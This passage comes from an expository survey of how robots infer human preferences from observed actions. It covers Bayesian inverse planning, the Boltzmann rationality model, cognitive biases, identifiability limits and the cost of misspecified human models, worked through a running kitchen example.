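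They also point out that in their model, the person's reward depends only on the person's own actions. That reward can represent "I like unloading the glasses" but not "I don't want the robot to touch the glasses", although the second is closer to what the person in the dishwasher example wants. The difference doesn't matter while the person is there to unload the glasses. But if the phone rings and the person leaves the room, a robot that has inferred only the first preference may unload the glasses itself. To prevent this, the person's reward would have to depend on the robot's actions too.

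### When a person passes something by

Suppose the cook walks past the lettuce. The cook may not want it, may not have seen it behind the milk, or may not be able to reach its shelf. The robot should respond differently in each case.

| Why the cook passed the lettuce | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Doesn't want it | Leave it where it is |
| Doesn't know it is there | Point it out |
| Can't reach it | Fetch it |

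If the robot considers only preferences, it has to explain every omission as a dislike. Suppose a cook making salad who knows about the lettuce walks past it one time in ten, and a cook making soup walks past it nine times in ten. If the robot starts from even odds and sees the cook walk past the lettuce, it becomes 90 per cent confident of soup. Now suppose there is an even chance that a cook making salad hasn't noticed the lettuce, and that such a cook also walks past it nine times in ten. The probability of soup falls to 64 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining probability is that the cook wants salad, hasn't noticed the lettuce and would like to be told where it is.

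In 2017, Baker and colleagues tested whether people make this kind of joint inference about what someone wants and believes. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spaces for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from the start. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared in the animation.

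Baker and colleagues made 78 animations by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the student's path. They analysed the 73 in which the student's behaviour made sense for a rational agent. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far space held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

Each candidate in their model was a combination of a desire and an initial belief. A desire gave a number to each truck, a belief gave a probability to each possible occupant of the far space, and every step cost the student a little. The candidates lay on a grid with roughly equal priors. For a single action, the calculation was:

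P(beliefs, desire, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

The model starts with a prior over what the student wants, what he believes, and where things are. It works out what he can see from where he is standing, updates his belief accordingly, and calculates how likely he would then be to take the step he took. The step is therefore evidence about his desire and belief together.

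Baker and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones. "TrueBelief" assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were. "NoCost" assumed that the student didn't mind how far they had to walk. "MotionHeuristic" didn't model the student's mind, and used ten fitted weights to link movement towards a truck with liking it or expecting it to be there. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Baker and colleagues fitted the models on some animations and tested them on others.

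| Model | Ratings of desire | Ratings of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that left out false beliefs failed to predict ratings of belief, as expected, but it also did worse at predicting ratings of desire. The second result is more useful to someone building a robot, because a robot that only needs to infer what the cook wants still has to consider what the cook knows.

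The figures slightly overstate how well the models did. Ratings of desire differed mainly between seven broad types of animation, and the full model predicted differences within a type hardly better than chance. The movement rule matched the full model on beliefs, but its predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the finer differences.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues reversed the problem. They told 176 people which of three food carts an agent preferred, showed them the agent's path with the carts hidden, and asked where the carts were. The full model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with at most 0.63 for the simpler models. A robot in a kitchen could use the same reasoning. If a cook who wants salad opens the fridge and takes nothing out, there is probably no lettuce left.

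These experiments measured how people interpret behaviour, and those interpretations may be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when walking towards food, but that observers assume too much rationality in other situations. A robot that copied human judgement would then make the same mistake.

### Inferring what a partner can do

Researchers have recently begun to infer a partner's abilities. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that abilities determine which actions a person can take, while preferences help explain which of those actions the person chooses. They also expect abilities to carry over between tasks better than preferences do. For example, someone who can't lift a heavy pan will have the same limitation in every recipe that needs one.

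In one method, each candidate is a list of abilities, such as being able to pick up a plate, each marked yes or no. A household tidying task has twenty abilities, which gives about a million possible lists, so the robot considers only a sample. For each sampled list, the robot plans how the two partners would do the task if the list were correct, and keeps the list if the plan resembles what actually happened. If picking up plates is marked yes in 30 of the 40 lists it keeps, the robot gives that ability a probability of 0.75. With simulated partners in the tidying task, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks.

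People were harder to model. In 225 games of a version of Overcooked recorded by Tisnikar and colleagues, the fifteen players often departed from the plan the robot had computed for their abilities. The robot then rejected correct lists because the person had chosen a different but equally possible way to work. The estimates became much better when the robot compared each list with several varied plans and kept it if any came close.

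This method assumes that the robot already knows the reward function, including any preferences about who does what. Most preference inference instead assumes that the robot knows what the person can do. If a cook dislikes carrying plates and the reward function leaves that out, the robot may conclude that the cook can't carry them.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem with a robot partner whose joints may be damaged. A robot that never bends its elbow past a certain angle may be unable to, or may not have needed to. The solution is to watch both members of the team. If two robots are carrying a beam and one can't turn far enough, the other has to compensate, and its unusual movements are evidence of its partner's limits. Similarly, if someone in a kitchen keeps handing the cook things from the top shelf, the robot has a clue that the cook may not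 be able to reach it.

Ye and colleagues tested this in three simulated carrying tasks, with 2,665, 172 and 475 candidate limits. For each candidate, they added the logarithm of its prior probability to a score for how well it predicted the movements of both robots. With two arms on fixed bases, using both robots' movements roughly halved the error compared with using only the damaged robot's. A helper then replaced the healthy robot and had to carry the object round obstacles that the earlier team had not faced. It succeeded in 93, 85 and 63 per cent of attempts, not far below the 96, 89 and 70 per cent when it was given the true limits. A helper trained by behaviour cloning never succeeded. However, the simulated robots behaved as the inference method assumed, and the method was given their goals.

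### What watching cannot settle

Even with a good list of candidates and unlimited observation, some questions about a person's preferences remain open. The condition for optimality in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows why a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If R lists the reward for each state, then for every action a that the strategy does not take:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

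Here P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed strategy, Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the strategy. The condition means that taking a different action for one step never leads, on average, to better states. If R is zero, every state has a value of zero, so no other action can lead to better states.

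Zero reward is easier to rule out if the human model allows for mistakes, as most do. Under such a model, someone who doesn't care what happens would choose at random. If a cook who wants soup starts with an onion with probability 0.6, as before, then starting with an onion on five separate days is about 19 times more likely for a cook who wants soup every day than for one who chooses at random among an onion, a lettuce and a knife.

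Other ambiguities remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour exactly as it was. One of these is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

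R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 when there is a whole onion on the counter and 0 otherwise. Fetching the onion now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the cook's reward. Chopping it on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel out. An observer could describe the cook as someone who loves fetching onions and hates chopping them, or as someone who is indifferent to both and wants soup, and both descriptions would predict the same behaviour.

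Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a faulty burner lights half the time. One cook gets 4 from a lit burner and 0 from an unlit one. Another gets 2 from turning the knob, whether or not the burner lights. Both expect 2, so if they are otherwise alike, they will behave identically while the burner is faulty. But repairing it would raise the first cook's reward to 4 and do nothing for the second. A robot deciding whether to repair the burner needs to know which cook it is working with, and watching the cook use the faulty burner can't reveal this. More sophisticated analysis of the same behaviour won't help either. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything calculated from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source.

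### A cook who hates soup

All of this assumes that the observer knows how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a strategy. Even if an observer knows the person's whole strategy, π, there are always many pairs of p and R for which p(R) = π.

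| What the cook wants | How the cook plans | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Picks the best action | Put the water on |
| To avoid soup at all costs | Picks the worst action every time | Hide the onions |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing it does matters |

All three cooks make soup, and they would also behave identically in every other kitchen, because the planner can account for whatever they do there. The second cook comes from reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner, so that the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which exactly opposite motives lead to the same action. Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence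 that he has the better hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, a cook who hates soup and fails to avoid it every time is about as simple as one who likes soup and makes it, because reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program. Preferring the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor, therefore gives little reason to choose between the two, even though the cook who likes soup seems simpler.

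The explanation that the cook follows a fixed routine does even better on simplicity. Any correct pair must contain enough information to reproduce the cook's strategy, so no pair can be much simpler than the strategy. The fixed routine is the strategy with a zero reward function attached, so it is about as simple as possible. A realistic account must also specify which of the cook's actions are mistakes, and how large and frequent the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but only as a conjecture. They prove the results about reversed signs and fixed routines for any reasonable programming language.

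If a robot can't rule out any of these pairs, it can't safely do much good. Whatever strategy it follows, there is some reward function consistent with the cook's behaviour under which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

### What narrows the choice

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and usually agree about cases like the cook's. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, such as that someone who crosses a room for an onion probably wants it. A builder can give the robot the same assumptions. In symbols, the probability of a strategy given a reward function is:

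P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all the ways a person might plan, and P(p) is the probability of each one. The builder has to choose P(p), because it can't be learned by observing the person. Almost any sensible choice rules out the cook who reliably does the opposite of what they want, so that cook is not much of a problem in practice.

The result matters more for ordinary mistakes. A cook who always puts a lot of salt in the soup may like salt or may misjudge the amount. The robot should leave the cook alone in the first case and warn them in the second. People disagree about cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and they note that people also change their minds about which choices are rational. A builder who treats every departure from the best recipe as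 a mistake is choosing whose judgement counts, and more data won't show whether that choice was right.

Watching the cook in a second kitchen can reveal rewards that can't be worked out from the first. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer knows how randomly a person chooses, and count what remains unknown. A kitchen with 100 states and six actions has 600 rewards, one for each action in each state. The probabilities of the six actions in a state add up to one, so watching the cook gives only five independent numbers per state, or 500 in total. That leaves 100 rewards free to vary. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can determine every reward, except for a constant added to all of them, by also watching the person in a second environment where actions have sufficiently different consequences and the person's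 reward function is the same. This is why moving the organic onions to another shelf revealed so much about the two cooks who had always gone left. Moving the onions would not expose a cook who hates soup and plans backwards, because the result depends on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, the robot has enough information if every reward function consistent with the evidence leads to the same result in the builder's intended use. Ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless when the robot only needs the best strategy, because shaping leaves that strategy unchanged in every kitchen. The robot therefore doesn't have to find out whether the cook loves fetching onions. Similarly, if the only candidates left are onion soup and leek soup, the robot can put the water on without knowing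 which one the cook wants.

How much an ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred rewards are used. Doubling all of a cook's rewards doesn't change which dish the cook prefers, so a robot that only serves the cook can ignore the difference. But a robot that adds the cook's reward to its own, as Zhao and colleagues' does, needs the scale. Suppose the team loses 3 in reward when the cook does the chopping instead of the robot. The robot should chop if chopping is worth 2 to the cook, but let the cook do it if it is worth 4.

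## Modelling how people act on their preferences

A cook who slightly prefers soup will sometimes start on a salad, but one who strongly prefers soup hardly ever will. The human model has to convert the strength of a preference into probabilities of actions. The probabilities used so far, such as the 0.6 for a soup cook who starts with an onion, were made up. A robot needs a rule that computes them from a reward function in any kitchen.

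### From values to probabilities

The usual rule starts with the *value* of each action, written Q, which is its immediate reward plus the reward the cook can expect afterwards. Suppose, for a cook who wants soup, fetching the onion has a value of 2, the knife 1 and the lettuce 0. For a cook who wants salad, the lettuce has a value of 2, the knife 1 and the onion 0.

A flawless soup cook would always fetch the onion. To allow for slips, assume that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their values, and write those odds as f(difference). The odds of onion over lettuce equal the odds of onion over knife multiplied by the odds of knife over lettuce, so f(2) = f(1) × f(1). More generally, f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y), and the only continuous functions that can give odds of this kind are exponentials, f(x) = exp(βx). The probabilities also have to add up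 to one, which gives:

P(action | preference, situation) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(each available action))

This is the Boltzmann rule, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the cook chooses at random, and as β grows the cook gets closer to always choosing the best action. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the rule the most popular model of random choice in research on inferring rewards.

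At β = 1, the three exponentials for a soup cook are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The cook therefore fetches the onion with probability 0.67, the knife with 0.24 and the lettuce with 0.09. For the robot, though, β matters most for how much it concludes from what it sees. An onion multiplies the odds of soup by exp(2β):

| β | One onion multiplies the odds of soup by | Probability of soup, from 0.5 | Probability of soup, from 0.2 |
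|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

If the cooks in this kitchen have a β of 0.5 and the robot assumes 2, it gives one onion the weight of four. Starting from even odds, it estimates that it will be wrong about 2 in every 100 cooks who begin with an onion, but it will be wrong about 27. If the cooks have a β of 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it gives soup a probability of 0.73 when guessing soup would be right 98 times in 100, and it may interrupt the cook with an unnecessary question. On a hot day, when the probability of soup starts at 0.2, the choice of β determines which dish the robot considers more likely after seeing the onion.

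A wrong β does less harm when the robot also has to learn the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so a change in the learned scale can compensate for an error in β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the loss from such an error. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large for a 20 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error. In the kitchen example, however, the values are fixed at 2, 1 and 0, so the scale cannot compensate and the whole error affects the robot's confidence.

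### Short horizons and systematic biases

The Boltzmann rule treats every mistake as a random slip, but people also err in consistent directions. Chan and colleagues organise these errors around the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a state s to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each state s′ that an action a could lead to, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. They average these sums over the states and pick the action with the highest average. Changing one part of this calculation produces one kind of error.

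| Part changed | Kind of error | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| max | Random slips | Fetches a lettuce now and then while making soup |
| P | Overestimating one's control or luck | Expects a faulty burner to light every time |
| r | Feeling losses more than gains | Avoids any recipe that might burn |
| The sum of present and future reward | Counting only the best moment | Judges a meal by its best mouthful |
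| γ | Short-sightedness | Makes whatever will be ready soonest |

Short-sightedness is probably the easiest bias to mistake for a preference. Suppose soup is worth 10 to the cook but takes four steps, and salad is worth 6 and takes one. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, soup has a discounted value of 8.1 and salad 5.7, so the cook makes soup. With γ at 0.6, the values are 1.3 for soup and 3.6 for salad, so the cook makes salad every evening despite liking soup better. A robot that assumes the cook is far-sighted will wrongly infer that the cook prefers salad.

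Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested whether allowing for short horizons helps to explain people's behaviour. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They trained several planners that shared one reward function but added up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (about two to five seconds) for drivers. Each planner used a learned estimate of the rewards after its last step. Another part of the model estimated how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

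In episodes held back from training, the model correctly predicted pedestrians' next action 65 per cent of the time and drivers' 72 per cent. The figures were 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method with an unlimited horizon, and 61 and 65 per cent for the chosen single fixed horizon. Behaviour cloning was the most accurate, at 69 and 79 per cent, but the reward function gave some indication of what people wanted. In six of ten types of road situation, people waited more often than they stepped forward, yet the learned reward favoured stepping forward in all ten. This makes sense if people wait only in order to get across.

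These results are good evidence that people's horizons vary, but weaker evidence that the new method infers preferences more accurately than the standard one. The two methods learned similar reward functions (correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers), and the participants' true rewards are unknown.

### Habits

Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter, who takes the longer route to work every day, isn't making a fresh mistake each morning. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a human model that mixes habit with the Boltzmann rule, where ν is the probability that the person acts from habit:

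P(action) = ν × P(action from habit) + (1 − ν) × P(action under the Boltzmann rule)

Suppose a cook starts by fetching an onion half the time, whatever the dish, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The cook fetches an onion first with probability 0.83 when making soup and 0.55 when making salad, so fetching an onion first multiplies the odds of soup by only 1.5. Fetching a lettuce first still multiplies the odds of salad by 7.4, because the cook never does that out of habit. Setting a lower β instead would weaken the evidence from both ingredients, even though the lettuce deserves full weight.

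People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier human models, even those that try to learn people's errors, treat the person's strategy as fixed. A cook in a new kitchen may open three wrong cupboards before finding the salt, then go straight to it a week later. A robot that fits one β to both weeks will treat the early wandering as stronger evidence of the cook's preferences than it is, and the later, more deliberate choices as weaker evidence than they are.

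### Options the person never saw

The Boltzmann rule sums over the actions the cook could have chosen, and the robot has to guess what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed the cheaper ones, and so seems to like flashy packaging.

If the lettuce is hidden behind the milk, the robot should also draw different conclusions from the cook's other choices. At β = 1, a salad cook who can't see the lettuce fetches the knife with probability 0.73 and the onion with probability 0.27. For a soup cook, these probabilities are reversed. The robot should therefore multiply the odds of salad by 2.7 if the cook fetches the knife, and the odds of soup by 2.7 if the cook fetches the onion. A robot that wrongly assumes the cook has seen the lettuce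 leaves the odds unchanged after the knife and multiplies the odds of soup by 7.4 after the onion.

Freedman and colleagues tested how well a robot acts when it has a wrong list of the routes a person could have chosen. Simulated people demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and the researchers ran 24 trials for each of five kinds of error in the list. They measured the robot's loss relative to a robot that had the correct list. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually acted as well as it would have with the correct list. But the mean loss was 2.06, and the worst was 24.7, when the best route was on the robot's list but unavailable to the person, and the person had other routes that the list left out. No other kind of error had a mean loss above 0.23.

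The same problem can arise when a robot infers a cook's preferences. Suppose the cook wants dinner quickly, doesn't know there are stock cubes, and decides to simmer bones for three hours instead of six. If the robot's list of options includes the cubes and the three-hour stock but not the six-hour one, the cook has picked the slowest option on it. The robot will infer that the cook enjoys slow cooking, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list of options. If the list included the six-hour stock, the robot could at least see that the cook had rejected a slower option.

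Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that records of behaviour often leave out things the person could observe, which can make the inferred rewards misleading. They developed a way to estimate how much might be missing and tried it on data from intensive care. For example, if a cook rejects a lettuce because it smells off, a robot that can't smell it may wrongly infer that the cook dislikes lettuce.

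### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues simulated people to test how much each bias interferes with inference, because an experimenter can't assign a real person a bias or know their true reward function. Their main test used 20 small random problems with 64 candidate reward functions each.

When the robot had the correct model of a person's bias, the bias often helped it infer their preferences. Every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot, given enough data, inferred more than it could from a perfectly rational person. A driving simulation with four candidate reward functions shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward function, so the robot typically gave the true one a probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove worse, but would leave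 the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 0.50.

The benefit disappeared when the robot had the wrong model. A robot that assumed Boltzmann errors in a person with a systematic bias could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. But an approximate model was often good enough. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually beat the Boltzmann assumption, as did a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness. It is therefore more useful for a builder to find out whether cooks are short-sighted than to measure β precisely.

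Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a tiny error in the human model can ruin the estimate when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose the robot sees the cook add 7.3 grams of salt. The cook dislikes salt but inexplicably likes amounts extremely close to 7.3 grams, and otherwise acts exactly as the robot's model predicts. The range is so narrow that the model is almost perfect, yet it is wrong about the one action the robot saw. For any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person like this for whom the squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

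Such a person is contrived, because the quirk has to match the data exactly. Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their preferences. If θ* is the true set of reward weights and θ̃ the estimate, then on average:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the bound. c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one set of weights from another. The condition broadly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this seemingly mild condition fails.

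They then checked the relationship in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. The researchers also trained a behaviour-cloning model on games by ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the human model got closer to the player's behaviour.

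This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues. Treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error, and a bound that grows steadily with the error still allows large errors to badly distort the inferred preferences. The bound is also useless when c is close to zero, as it is when different preferences lead to nearly the same behaviour. Small errors can also make the inferred reward function wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong human model almost always produces a wrong reward function.

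### Learning the human model from data

*Supervised Reward Inference* describes the two remaining options as assuming a human model or learning one from data. Behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their way of planning, so learning the model requires some independent information about what people want.

Gambling experiments are one source of evidence on how people choose, because the researchers know what each choice pays. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing psychological theory, but a mixture of the classic theories matched its performance with far less data.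 A builder with a few weeks of kitchen recordings is closer to the 90-pair case, and should probably start from a known list of biases.

The older results mostly concern a person with one bias of constant strength. Recent work lets the human model change from one choice to the next, as Kim and colleagues do with planning horizons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do it with β. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns from their choices. A second language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then:

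β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The threshold t sets how much suspicion it takes to lower β, and k sets how abruptly β falls. A trusted choice gets a β near 1, while a suspect one gets a β near 0, so it hardly affects the reward model. Together, three suspect choices with a β of 0.1 each affect the model less than one trusted choice with a β of 0.9.

Horter and colleagues trained a model on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with three biased answers for every sound one. The trained model gave the sound answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before training and about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. The improvement is striking, but the researchers simulated the biased choices, and the gain depended on how accurately the second model detected bias. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points where that model was more than 85 per cent accurate,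 but barely changed where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because the method uses a language model to decide which human choices to take seriously.

### When no candidate explains the cook

One odd action is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. At β = 1, the model predicts that about one soup cook in eleven will start by fetching a lettuce. A run of actions that are improbable under every candidate preference is stronger evidence, and an action the model treats as impossible is the strongest. Freedman and colleagues advise that the robot fall back on a safe default when it observes such an impossible action.

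*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating β as a measure of confidence in the model instead of as a trait of the person. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is sensible but looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. The paper's robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person.

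In the kitchen example, suppose eggs are a fourth thing to fetch, worth 0 for both soup and salad, and the robot initially gives β = 0 and β = 2 equal probability. The cook, who wants an omelette, fetches eggs. For either dish, fetching eggs has a probability of 0.016 at β = 2 and 0.25 at β = 0, so the robot's probability that β is 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If the cook then fetches an onion for the omelette, the robot gives soup a probability of 0.55. With β fixed at 2, it would have given soup a probability of 0.98.

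Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recordings of 16 people walking, with a simulated drone that had to cross the same room. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, the drone did about as well as those with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people had to walk around an unexpected spill, it kept further away from them than either of the others and still reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know about, it kept a similar distance and was several seconds faster. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, so the test shows only that the method helps a robot stay out of someone's way.

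A robot that has lost confidence also needs a way to regain it. Before each new observation, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) mixes a little of the robot's original belief about β into its current one. If the probability of β = 2 has fallen to 0.001, mixing in one tenth of an original 0.5 raises it to about 0.05, and a few predictable actions can then restore the robot's confidence. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) discounts old evidence in a similar way, but estimates how many rounds of reasoning about each other's actions best explain the person's behaviour. So far it has been tested only in simulation.

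Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to preferences in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot arm learned how to carry a cup from demonstrations, considering only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person showed it how to keep the cup near the table, it found the right weights for these features with a fairly high β, even though the demonstration was imperfect. Distance from the person's body wasn't one of the features. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the body, the robot's probabilities were spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of β.

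At β = 0 every candidate predicts the same behaviour, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot in effect ignores the demonstration. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask what the person wants if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every candidate. The β values are comparable only if all the candidates' rewards are on the same scale, because larger rewards could otherwise make up for a lower β.

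Lowering β doesn't help when a wrong candidate explains the behaviour well. The short-sighted cook who makes salad every evening looks like one who prefers it, so β stays high. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as the list of candidates grows, because almost any single action will fit one of them, and they think only more varied evidence can solve it. For example, on an evening when both dishes are already made, the short-sighted cook will probably take the soup, which would give a robot that had settled on salad evidence against its model.

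## Computing preferences from observed actions

Given a list of candidate preferences, a prior and a human model, a robot can compute how probable each candidate is. With two dishes as candidates, this takes a few multiplications after each action. Computing the action probabilities that go into this update takes much more computation. To predict how likely a soup cook is to fetch an onion, the robot has to work out how useful the onion is to a soup cook, which it does by planning the whole meal as a soup cook would. It has to repeat this planning for every other candidate.

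### Updating after every action

In this example, β = 1 and the values are the same as before. If the cook wants soup, the onion is worth 2, the knife 1 and the lettuce 0. If the cook wants salad, the onion and lettuce values are swapped. The robot initially considers soup and salad equally likely, then watches the cook fetch a knife and then two onions.

| The cook fetches | Probability if the cook wants soup | Probability if the cook wants salad | Probability of soup afterwards |
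|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| a knife | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| an onion | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| a second onion | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Each posterior becomes the prior for the next action, so the robot doesn't have to store what the cook did earlier. In pseudocode:

```
belief = {soup: 0.5, salad: 0.5}

each time the cook takes an action:
    for each dish in belief:
        Q = plan(dish, kitchen)        # value of every available action
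        likelihood = exp(β × Q[action]) / sum of exp(β × Q[a]) over all a
        belief[dish] = belief[dish] × likelihood
    divide every entry of belief by their total
    update kitchen to show what the action changed
```

This method is online Bayesian inverse planning. It takes the candidates, their priors, a planner and β, and computes new probabilities for the candidates after every action.

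The table counts the second onion as a new choice with the same values as the first, which is reasonable if the soup needs two onions. If the cook took both because they were in the same net, the second onion adds no evidence and the robot's estimate should stay at 0.88.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the cook wants the same dish throughout. Suppose the cook switches from soup to salad after the second onion and fetches two lettuces. The robot's probability for soup then returns to 0.50, although the cook now wants salad. If the robot allowed a 5 per cent chance of a change of dish before each action, its probability for soup would still reach 0.98 after the onions, but would fall to 0.18 after the lettuces.

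The same loop can track beliefs along with goals, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), but this takes more planning. If a robot considers two possible dishes and whether the cook has noticed the lettuce, it has four combinations of goal and belief and needs a plan for each.

The line that calls the planner takes the most time to run. If each plan takes a tenth of a second, planning for two dishes takes no noticeable time. The 125 combinations of three feature weights counted earlier take about 12 seconds, and the almost ten million combinations of ten weights take 11 days. The robot can compute the values in advance and store them, because they don't depend on what the cook does today. But it has to start again whenever the kitchen changes in a way the plans didn't cover.

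### Fitting weights to recorded behaviour

When there are too many sets of weights to list, a robot can search for the set that best fits a record of past behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a widely used way to do this. The inputs are recorded paths, a map of how actions change the state, and a list of features. The output is one weight per feature.

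Their human model gives a probability to each whole path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions:

P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, θ contains the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Many other distributions would produce the same average feature totals as the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues chose this one because it has maximum entropy, which means it favours some paths over others only as much as needed to match those totals.

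To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares what the person did with what the current weights predict. The direction in which to change the weights is the gradient:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

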